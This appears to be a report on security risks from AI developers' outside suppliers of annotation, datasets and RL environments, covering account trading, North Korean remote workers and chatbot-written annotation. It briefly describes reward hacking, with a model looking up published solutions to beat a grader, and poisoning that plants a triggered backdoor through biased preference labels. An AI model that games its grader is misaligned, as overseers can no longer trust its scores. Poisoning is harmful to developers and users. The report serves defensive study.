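# Security risks from outside suppliers of annotation, datasets and reinforcement learning environments

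## What AI developers buy from outside suppliers, and what can go wrong

Companies that build large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy much of their training material from outside suppliers, also called vendors. Some suppliers sell annotation, which means labels, rankings and written examples that people produce by hand. Others sell finished datasets. A newer group sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a task and receives a score.

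Material from a supplier changes how a model behaves, because training on it makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A developer that finds a bad batch months later has to correct the fault with further training or go back to an earlier version of the model, because it cannot simply remove the batch's effects. To do their work, a supplier's staff also often have to see the developer's instructions, its unreleased models, or conversations that members of the public had with a model without expecting a person to read them.

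### Annotation, datasets and environments

An annotator is someone a supplier pays to label, rank, write or correct material for training or testing a model. For chatbots, the classic product is preference data, which annotators produce by reading two or more answers to the same question and recording which is better. The developer uses these records to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the annotators' judgements, and then uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. A limited number of human judgements therefore determines the scores of far more answers that no human reads, which makes the judgements valuable to developers and a target for tampering.

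Expert work has partly replaced simple ratings. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), explains why. Models could learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for advertising copy or a financial analysis, so developers now pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers write the ideal answer to go with the rubric, or write out each step towards that answer like a chatbot thinking aloud.

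A developer that buys a finished dataset deals less with the people who made it. Snorkel AI, a San Francisco company, sells the data its specialists produce rather than billing for their hours, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. A supplier can also sell the same dataset more than once. Micro1, another American supplier, earns a gross margin of 80 to 90 percent on such ready-made data, according to Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch.

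Barber and Denain explain how environments work in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. An environment consists of the actions the model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or the state of a mock application. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which may be a test, a program, or another model with a rubric. In an imitation of Excel, for example, the prompt might ask for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a reference solution. The model attempts the same task many times, and training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored well. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Several people in the industry told Barber and Denain that they therefore want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent.

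All of this depends on the grader, and graders have flaws. Reward hacking means exploiting such a flaw to earn reward without doing the intended task. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search for a published solution or look at later versions of a code repository.

Environments are also software that the customer has to run. Suppliers often ship them as Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses the public benchmark SWE-rebench to show how coding tasks are made. The benchmark's makers began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to some 30,000 open-source projects, and discarded the unsuitable ones. For each remaining candidate, a language model read the project's files and wrote installation instructions. The pipeline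 then built the project in a container and ran its tests. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix, every such test passed after it, and nothing that had worked before broke. This left 21,336 tasks. Each contains code by strangers, other software which that code depends on, and installation instructions written by a model. Kourabi and Patel expect that developers use a similar process in-house.

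### One job, from the developer to the annotator and back

A developer that wants its chatbot to write better marketing copy might draw up instructions and hire a supplier. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology publication, writes that individual teams or even individual researchers often sign their own contracts, while at OpenAI a central data team manages the suppliers.

The supplier then has to find workers. The 凤凰网 translation tells the story of an out-of-work content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya. She saw a LinkedIn post in which the recruiter Crossing Hurdles offered copywriting work at $45 an hour and up. The link led to Mercor, a supplier in San Francisco. She eventually did a webcam interview with an AI interviewer, and Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She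 joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then the ideal answers, then the rubrics. Each task took hours. Finished work went to reviewers and then to a customer whom managers called only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

A subcontracting chain is a series of companies and people like this, between the developer and whoever does the work. It can be longer than Katya's. Kourabi and Patel describe environment companies that hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash, then sell the copies to AI developers. In what Mercor calls world-building projects, lawyers, bankers or consultants act out the work of a real team and produce a hundred or more files about, say, an invented mining company considering entering the data-centre business.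 A second team uses those files to devise tasks that the model fails, and writes new rubrics and answers for them. Many people have then worked on the product the developer receives, and the developer hired only a minority of them itself.

Developers have to share a lot with suppliers to get this work done. Annotators need the instructions and the prompts. Those who compare a model's answers or look for requests on which it fails also need access to the model, which may be unreleased. Some need real conversations. Katya's next project, for example, was to rate chats between a chatbot and actual users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Even a list of tasks shows where a model is weak and what the developer means to fix. Barber and Denain say that some developers build environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

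Suppliers deliver labels, written answers, rubrics, recordings, office files and, for environments, executable code. The people who produce these know little about where they go. Projects have code names, and workers who discover the client's identity are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. These rules help hide the developer's name but do less to protect its material, which annotators can still see on their screens.

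### The market in late 2026

Mercor has grown faster than most. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the chief executive's announcement of 10 November, reports $750 million in new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, and more than five million experts in the company's network. Mercor had earlier told The Verge's reporter that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, so unless that number has multiplied since the spring, most of the five million are registered but not working in a given week.

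Foody also claims $3 billion in gross annualised revenue and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Few of those customers account for much of the revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises in Chinese a financial document that The Information described in July. The document put Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and about two thirds of revenue went to the contractors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

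Its older rivals are Surge AI and Scale AI. Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, according to *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025), and Forbes values it at about $24 billion. Scale AI says its workforce includes more than 700,000 graduates. It lost several of its biggest customers after Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025. Smaller suppliers are growing quickly too. Snorkel, which draws on tens of thousands of specialists, increased its annualised revenue from roughly $20 million to over $350 million within a year. Micro1's gross annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months.

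Environments account for a good part of this growth. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Labelling companies have also entered the market. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that nearly half of Scale AI's new data projects involved environments by February. In July, Mercor agreed to buy the environment maker Deeptune. Halluminate, which has nine people, builds simulated financial work. Its chief executive told Shao that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers.

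Most of this trade is private, so Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment startups, newer AI developers and leading AI developers, nine in calls and nine in writing. Respondents said that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and that a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack might cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, so developers that want to save money will often train on the same environments as their competitors and share any faults in them. These figures are rough and come from a small group, some of whom sell environments themselves.

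Quality worried the interviewees more than price. They named resistance to reward hacking as the most important property of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Another said that finding experts is easy, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is hard. The large labelling companies offer this management and quality control, as well as a large workforce. One founder said of them, "they have the guys". A researcher at one of the younger developers asked how anyone makes sure that contractors are not just using chatbots, or that they are "actually verified".

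The best-known figure for spending on environments comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain also describe this as a discussion, but Çelebi, writing the same month, calls it a reported plan. Neither gives a figure for what Anthropic later spent. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

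Some of the work is moving back in-house. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team, and xAI has hired its own tutors since it began. But developers that bring work in-house still buy from outside suppliers, and Anthropic has often been the first customer of new companies that sell reinforcement learning environments.

### Two harms and five causes

A problem with an outside supplier can corrupt a developer's training or expose sensitive information. When training is corrupted, the model learns something the developer did not intend. The cause may be noise from bad labels, or it may be poisoning, where someone deliberately alters training data or rewards to change what the model learns. A poisoned model may carry a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Unauthorised people may also obtain prompts, training methods,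 access to a model, users' conversations or annotators' personal data.

Either harm can come from a worker who is careless, fraudulent or hostile, or from a supplier that has been hacked or whose interests conflict with its customer's. Mercor is an example of a hacked supplier. In March 2026 it disclosed an attack linked to LiteLLM, which is open-source software, according to Futurism's *AI Exploitation*. In the table below, the examples of the fraudulent and hostile workers are invented for illustration, and the other three are reported events.

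| Cause | Likely harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Careless worker | Corrupted training | A retail expert, short of time, turns off the monitoring software and has chatbots help with her tasks (凤凰网) |
| Fraudulent worker | Both | A lawyer passes the supplier's checks, then rents the account to someone with no legal training |
| Hostile worker | Both | An annotator prefers harmful answers whenever a chosen phrase appears, or copies prompts for a competitor |
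| Hacked supplier | Exposed information, possibly both | Mercor in 2026 (Futurism) |
| Supplier with conflicting interests | Mostly exposed information | Scale AI, once Meta owned 49 percent of it (CNA) |

Careless, hostile and fraudulent annotators can all produce the same wrong label, but a check that catches one kind will miss another. A careless annotator's mistakes tend to be scattered, and a second person working on the same item will often notice them. A hostile annotator can choose which items to mislabel and label the rest correctly. A fraudulent annotator may do good work, but someone the supplier never vetted is still reading the developer's material.

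Working conditions can also make people careless. The retail expert in the table had her time allowance per task cut from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. A contractor in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* had a similar experience on a project for a leading developer. The client cut the time for each task, overruns went unpaid, and the workforce tripled, so more people competed for the same tasks. Customers who buy on those terms are partly responsible for the errors that result.

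A supplier can have conflicting interests even if no rival owns it. If it serves several developers, it learns what each is working on and earns more by selling to all of them. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, has claimed that some of his competitors sell data to Chinese developers and that the results show in the model Kimi K3. His claim may be biased because he competes with these companies, but Kourabi and Patel also believe that Surge sells to Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

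Buyers can have conflicts of interest too. Individual researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate, according to its chief executive. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that insiders from the same three companies helped to fund another environment maker. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), published in October, reports that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, joined a funding round for a third. Where researchers can make their own contracts, as Palazzolo describes, a researcher could choose a supplier that they partly own, and would have some reason to be lenient about its faults. None of these reports describes a purchase that went wrong in this way.

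## False identities, traded accounts and state-linked workers

AI developers rarely meet the people who annotate their data, so they depend on suppliers to know who those people are. Suppliers mostly check identity online when a worker opens an account, and anyone who later obtains the account can work under that worker's name. Account trading, which means selling, renting or sharing a verified account so that someone else does the work, has become a business. North Korea runs a much larger business that exploits the same weakness by placing its citizens in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names.

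### What a check at sign-up establishes

According to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, a new worker on a typical platform enters a name, address and phone number, and confirms the number through a link. The worker then provides an identity document and tax details and sets up payment, usually through PayPal. The platform checks that the phone number and address match the country, and its software looks for signs that the worker is connecting from somewhere else. If everything matches, the account is "ready to task".

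Many platforms also interview applicants. Bianet reports that at Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, an AI avatar runs a video assessment that scores technical depth and speech patterns, including words per minute. The assessment tests whether applicants can do the work, but it provides little evidence of their identity unless the platform also compares the face on camera with their identity document. Even then, it verifies only who was present during the call.

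These checks do not show who is using an account weeks later, because anyone with the password can log in. A confirmed phone number shows only that someone with access to the phone agreed to the registration. A passport image and a matching selfie show that the passport's owner was probably at the camera that day. Payment details show only where the money is first sent.

A careful identity check at sign-up can catch someone using a stolen passport, because the person on camera is not the passport's owner, but it cannot catch someone who registers under their own identity and later rents out the account. Stricter screening may even raise the price of these accounts, since rejected applicants have a reason to pay for one. Mercor, for example, claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants.

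Workers can get around location checks by using residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary household connection in the right country. These are harder to spot than commercial VPNs, services that hide a user's location, which platforms can recognise because their internet addresses are well known. AlgorithmWatch interviewed taskers, who work on other people's accounts, and all of them claimed to use residential proxies to get around Outlier's location blocking.

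### The market for verified accounts

Demand for traded accounts comes from differences in pay. Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires freelancers, pays the customary rate in the worker's country, so a mathematician in Nairobi can earn far more through an Italian account than through a Kenyan one. Many Kenyans also have experience with this kind of work, because Outlier's sister platform Remotasks employed people there on a large scale until it closed its Kenyan business in March 2024.

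AlgorithmWatch's reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, entered this market under two invented names. As "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members whose organiser advertised verified Outlier accounts. Someone called "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's personal details and began to register an Outlier account with them through a Spanish residential proxy. Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone, and its system prompted him to upload his photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they showed that a stranger abroad could begin a registration in someone else's name, but not that the account would have passed verification. The only evidence that Felix obtained ten false accounts a day is his own claim.

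Bartolome also tried to buy an account. "Rehan" offered him one for $70 that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After Bartolome paid, Rehan asked for another $30 for software, and then for $50 more. Bartolome refused the last request and never received anything for his $100. Buyers have nobody to complain to because they are breaking the rules themselves, and some of the accounts on offer probably do not exist.

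In the second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian with an Outlier account who would pay a tasker 40 percent of its earnings. At Rehan's $35 an hour, the tasker would get $14 and Tudor, who did none of the work, would keep $21. A man in India replied with an offer of access to an Indian account for $25, which is cheap because Indian rates are low. Six Kenyans were interested in doing the work. One of them, Victor, called the terms "not bad" but said that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half. Jonathan, who specialised in mathematical problems, wanted to prove his experience on an Italian account. He sent Tudor, a stranger on Facebook, images with dates and project names, details that suppliers hide from their own staff.

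Another Kenyan, Mugo, said his team of taskers had nowhere to work because Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He was sure that the proxies were not to blame, but he did not know what had given him away. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had started to ban many more people. Outlier therefore does catch some of this activity, but Victor thought that people lost their accounts mainly through bad work. If he is right, ordinary quality control removes the incompetent taskers and leaves the good ones in place.

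AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that the company also monitors behaviour in real time, investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell. Mugo, for example, introduced himself as a project lead at Remotasks, which had already left the country. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* better shows how widespread the trade is. Its reporters found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake AI training accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters asked about the trade. They also saw internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought fraudulent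 accounts, duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years, and had barred users in some countries from certain projects. The number of groups does not show how many working accounts there are, though, and no platform has published an estimate of how many of its accounts are fake or used by someone other than their owner.

Account trading began in other kinds of gig work. Facebook groups have reportedly sold Uber and DoorDash accounts that let buyers skip background checks and driving licence rules (Morris, 2025, *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts*). Not everyone involved is a criminal. Specialists told AlgorithmWatch that relatives often take turns on one account, and that friends lend accounts to migrants who have no right to work.

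When an account changes hands, whatever the motive, someone unvetted can read the AI developer's prompts. If the contract or the law restricts access to the material by country, the developer may be in breach without knowing it. One person with many accounts could also submit the same false judgement under several names, making it look as if several people agreed.

### North Korean remote workers

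North Korea sends skilled programmers to work remotely for foreign companies that do not know who they are hiring, and the workers pass their wages on to the state. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts the income at an estimated $800 million a year.

The operative is the North Korean who holds the job. He often needs an interview stand-in, whose face or accent fits the application, to appear on camera in his place. He may also need a domestic facilitator, who lives in the employer's country, receives the company laptop and keeps it connected at home so that the operative can control it from abroad. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. Facilitators also move money. In a case covered by HR Dive, a group in the United States set up shell companies with their own websites and bank accounts, and received at least $696,000 between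 2021 and October 2024.

*People, Process, Personas*, a report by the security company Nisos, describes one such cell using the cell's internal messages and records. Nisos attributes the cell to the North Korean state with high confidence. Between December 2024 and September 2025, its 22 operatives sent at least 166,893 job applications, or nearly 28 per operative per day. They received at least 76 offers, which is about one for every 2,200 applications and an average of three or four per operative. Nisos sells investigations to employers, so it gains if the threat looks large, but these are specific counts for a single group.

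The cell had an administrator, a manager and team leaders. Each North Korean operative ran one to four personas, which the cell built from the details of real people and used as references for one another. Candidates used software that coached them during interviews. Once hired, some operatives did everything themselves. Others did the work while an American facilitator attended the meetings, and the two probably split the pay equally, as Victor and his Canadian did. In a third arrangement, the operative attended the meetings and hired an outsider to do the work.

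American authorities have targeted the facilitators. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the FBI dismantled more than 40 laptop farms in Texas and seized nearly 200 devices in September 2026. In October, prosecutors unsealed an indictment covering a scheme that took more than $3 million from 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. The security firm CrowdStrike found an average of two new laptop farms a day in September 2026, so the Texas raids can only have removed part of the network.

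The United States and ten allies had issued a joint warning on 31 July, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It covers online work platforms as well as employers. In one method it describes, people in third countries supply images of their identity documents, and North Korean operatives use these to register accounts and then do the work themselves. Apart from the nationality, this is what Felix proposed to Bartolome. Heiner, in *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, describes how North Korean workers on GitHub and the freelance site Upwork have begun to recruit such collaborators, some of whom do not know whom they are helping.

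The scheme is also spreading beyond IT jobs. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) summarises several investigations by the security firm Huntress. In August 2026 Huntress investigated a sales and marketing employee who had been hired 13 days earlier. The employee appeared to have taken the identity of a man whose name, birth date and photograph the police had published after his arrest. In February Huntress identified three suspected North Koreans at an Australian healthcare company. Two of them had suspiciously similar passports, and electronic bills submitted as proof of address contained odd wording. The sales case is more relevant to annotation, because developers now pay for marketing and business skills as well as for code.

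No confirmed case of a North Korean worker on an annotation platform appears to be public. The risk is inferred from similar hiring conditions, because annotation platforms recruit strangers online, pay them remotely and seldom see them. The closest to direct evidence is *U.S., Japan, and ROK Join Mandiant*, a US State Department notice from August 2025, which lists freelance platforms and AI industries among the businesses that North Korean workers commonly target, though "AI industries" covers much more than labelling. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes a suspected operative who posed as a Floridian and applied to Nisos for a remote job as an AI architect, which is a software role rather than annotation work.

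State-linked workers may be less common in annotation than in software, because annotation projects stop without notice and an operative with a quota to meet would presumably prefer a salary. However, annotators work on their own computers, so an operative would not need a laptop farm. Makers of RL environments may be more exposed than annotation or software companies, since some of them hire overseas developers to copy websites, and web development is the kind of work the joint alert describes.

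### Wages, theft, extortion and sabotage

Wages are by far the best documented motive. Okta, which sells identity software, calls raising funds the primary objective and treats espionage and extortion as outliers. The cell that Nisos followed avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have become suspicious. The October indictment also fits this motive, because $3 million from 70 companies is about $43,000 per company, which looks like wages rather than theft.

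The joint alert also warns of data and cryptocurrency theft, and CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion* describes a worker in Serbia who took about $175,000 in cryptocurrency from the company that had hired him. Extortion is rarer, but WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes an FBI notice about workers who held stolen code for ransom after they were discovered, and adds that some workers have published the code.

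The joint alert does not mention sabotage, and there appears to be no public case of a North Korean worker corrupting training data. A worker who is there for the wages has good reason to label accurately, because he would lose the account for bad labels. The more likely harm is that someone who answers to a hostile government reads the developer's instructions and its model's answers, and could copy them if his superiors asked. Paying him may also break sanctions law, however good his work is. A state that wanted to poison a model could still use the same false accounts, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because few people are looking.

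### Checks after sign-up

The most direct remedy is to repeat the identity check during the work. Outlier has its contributors submit identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona, and workers say they have to do so repeatedly, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Such checks should work best when they are unannounced and mid-task, since an account owner in Toronto would then have to be awake and available whenever his tasker in Nairobi is working. They will do little if the owner is in the same room as the tasker, and they can't stop the tasker from resuming work once the camera is off. Manipulated video could also defeat the check, and the joint alert lists it as a warning sign.

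Platforms can monitor device and location signals continuously. The governments that issued the alert advise them to look for several accounts on one internet address, one account on several addresses within a short time, and accounts that stay logged in unusually long or record an unnatural number of hours. They also suggest checking whether the same identity document has been used to open more than one account. Signals like these probably explain the blocking of Mugo's 40 accounts better than the proxies do, because a team working in one place tends to leave shared traces across its accounts. Outlier has not said how it found them.

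All of these signals have innocent explanations. Two sisters may share a flat, and a student may move between a library and a café. Some platforms also encourage suspicious-looking activity through their bonuses. Thomas Le Bonniec of the Paris research collective DiPLab told Reuters that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That averages one task about every seven minutes without sleep, so the activity of an honest worker who earned the bonus would look much like that of several people sharing an account.

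Monitoring can catch people who got past hiring checks. In Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip*, the security firm LevelBlue describes a suspected operative who passed a company's checks, started on 15 August 2025 and worked with sensitive customer data. Security software raised alerts, and the company dismissed him within ten days. That is quick for an ordinary employer but may be too slow for an annotation project, since one at Mercor stopped two days after a worker named Katya joined it.

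Payment matching compares the name on the account with the name on the bank or PayPal account that receives the money. It is cheap, and it should catch someone who buys an account and changes the payment details to their own. It does not catch someone who rents an account, because the money still goes to the rightful owner, who privately passes on a share. A tasker can work on a rented account for months without a payment mismatch.

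Interviewing workers in person before they start, as the joint alert recommends, would stop most of the people AlgorithmWatch spoke to. But the alert also warns that North Koreans now use proxies for face-to-face contact. In July 2026 the FBI discovered a North Korean remote worker at a US federal agency, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency* (2026). One would expect a federal agency to vet workers better than a gig platform does, though this worker may have come in through a contractor.

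In-person onboarding also conflicts with how quickly annotation suppliers fill projects. 凤凰网 reports that Katya's second offer from Mercor came with an introductory video call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A supplier working at that speed cannot send every worker to an office first. It could do so for a small group working on unreleased models or dangerous subjects, where the developer would have the most to lose if someone unknown saw the material.

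### False alarms and honest workers

Even an accurate identity check produces many false alarms if most workers are honest. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 1 percent of them false. Its check catches 95 percent of the false accounts but also flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It would then flag 950 false accounts and 1,980 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
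|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest workers | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,930 | 97,070 | 100,000 |

The check flags 2,930 accounts, of which 950, or 32 percent, are false. A platform that suspended every flagged account would suspend about two honest people for every impostor and still miss 50 false accounts. The result depends heavily on how common false accounts are. If 10 percent of accounts were false instead of 1 percent, 84 percent of the flagged accounts would be false. Since no platform publishes that share, outsiders cannot tell whether a wave of bans is mostly justified.

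A second check on flagged accounts only, such as a live call with a trained reviewer, would greatly reduce the number of honest accounts wrongly flagged. If it had the same error rates as the first check, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm about 900 of the 950 false accounts and wrongly confirm only about 40 of the 1,980 honest ones. This would require 2,930 calls, and the number of false accounts missed would rise from 50 to about 98.

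Repeating the first check every month would flag more honest workers. If each round independently flagged 2 percent of them, more than a fifth would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with poor cameras or old passport photographs. Detection of impostors would also be uneven, since someone renting an account will pass all twelve checks if its owner appears for each one.

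A worker can lose money over a false alarm. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Outlier's notice on screen monitoring, under which automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases based on a single screen image. On monitored projects, the software takes an image about once a minute and may capture private messages or other people's information. Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It may keep identity data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform.

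In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The group argues that the repeated face checks are invasive and break European rules on biometric data. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, none received an answer. A worker who cannot see that data would struggle to contest a suspension based on it. Some of the complaints concern advertising trackers from companies such as TikTok and Facebook. These trackers have no obvious role in preventing account fraud.

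Scale AI called the claims unfounded in Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said that it uses standard tools to verify identity and protect clients' information, and that it tells workers about these tools and requires their consent. Popular AI points out, however, that Scale's own notice bases screen monitoring on the company's legitimate interests rather than on consent, and that a worker who refuses cannot take paid sessions on the projects that require it. Regulators have not ruled on any of this.

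Collecting more proof of identity creates a new risk, since the supplier then has to guard a store of passports and face scans. The attackers who hit Mercor in 2026 reportedly took identity documents. Screening can also lead to discrimination. The joint alert advises employers to be wary of profiles with unnatural phrasing and of people who charge less than the market rate, but both descriptions fit plenty of honest applicants from poorer countries. Holland & Knight's lawyers remind employers that antidiscrimination, immigration and privacy law still apply when they look for impostors. A platform that bars a whole country doesn't have to judge individuals, but it shuts out every honest worker there and gives those who still want the work a reason to rent someone else's account.

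## Careless and machine-written annotation, and how it is detected

Even if a supplier knows who its annotators are, it still has to check whether they did the work. Annotators can guess, copy from one another or paste the task into a chatbot, and the way suppliers pay them often makes this tempting.

### Why annotators cut corners

When a supplier pays per task, an annotator who finishes in half the time earns twice as much per hour, as long as nobody rejects the work. Time limits also encourage rushing. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Bird and Schepers held more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier runs a timer on the worker's screen. A worker who exceeds the limit can abandon the task unpaid or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a worwho also runs out of overtime earns nothing. One worker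 said one-hour tasks are generally too hard to finish in an hour.

Unclear instructions make this worse. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document, and Outlier's system then flagged two issues. The teacher fixed one but could not work out what the other was, and faced losing the whole payment. Someone in that position may well make random changes until the warning disappears.

Projects also change or disappear, and annotators who expect this have little reason to study long guidelines. John, a British worker, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, which lowers his starting rate of $15 an hour to about $11. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never began. A Mercor contractor told Business Insider that the company had shut down one project and replaced it with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less.

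These interviews show why people might work carelessly, but not how often they do. The retail expert whose time allowance was shrinking did start using chatbots.

Working conditions may also affect annotators who are trying to be honest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that these conditions could shift preference labels in a consistent direction, which the reward model would then learn. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists two errors that would be easy to make in a hurry: preferring the longer answer because it looks more helpful, and preferring a wrong answer because it is fluent.

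### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 Inc. magazine investigation based on internal Scale AI documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme was meant to have specialists in various fields help train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and explanations written by ChatGPT, labelled as spam in the documents.

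A former queue manager at Remotasks, Scale's other platform, said that customers required contributors to have certain degrees, but nobody checked whether they did. Another team once sent the manager's group 800 spammers. According to former contractors, Scale still paid many of these spammers because it had too few reviewers to catch them. Some of those it caught came back through a VPN. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect machine-written text, and staff were instructed in memos to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

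Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true, since a company that checks for spam will have documents about it. Neither Landymore's summary nor Scale's statement gives the most important figure, which is how much spam reached Google. The former contractors saw what was in their own queues and would not necessarily know what Scale filtered out later.

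### How many annotators use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early and much-quoted estimate. Around 1 June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. Forty-four workers submitted 46 distinct summaries. General-purpose detectors worked badly. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers therefore trained their own detector on human summaries from before ChatGPT and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT.

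The detector rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) as more likely than not to be machine-written. When the researchers required 98 percent certainty, the number fell to 15 (33 percent). With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 to 61 percent. Keystroke logs gave the detector some support. They showed that five people had typed their whole summary without pasting, and the detector classed all five as human at the stricter setting.

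Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising. The group repeated the summarising task in July 2023 on Prolific, which recruits people for academic research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a model. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28 percent for those who got no special instructions and 16 percent for those who were asked not to use a chatbot and saw the text as an image they could not copy from. Asking workers afterwards was little help. Of 31 who finished impossibly fast or pasted in bits of ChatGPT's interface, and so had almost certainly used a model, only 11 admitted it.

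These estimates are more than three years old, and later figures for Prolific are lower. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific, but 84 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have answered many times. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged nobody. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* puts the share at about 9 percent of 928 Prolific participants, based on keystrokes from May to July 2025.

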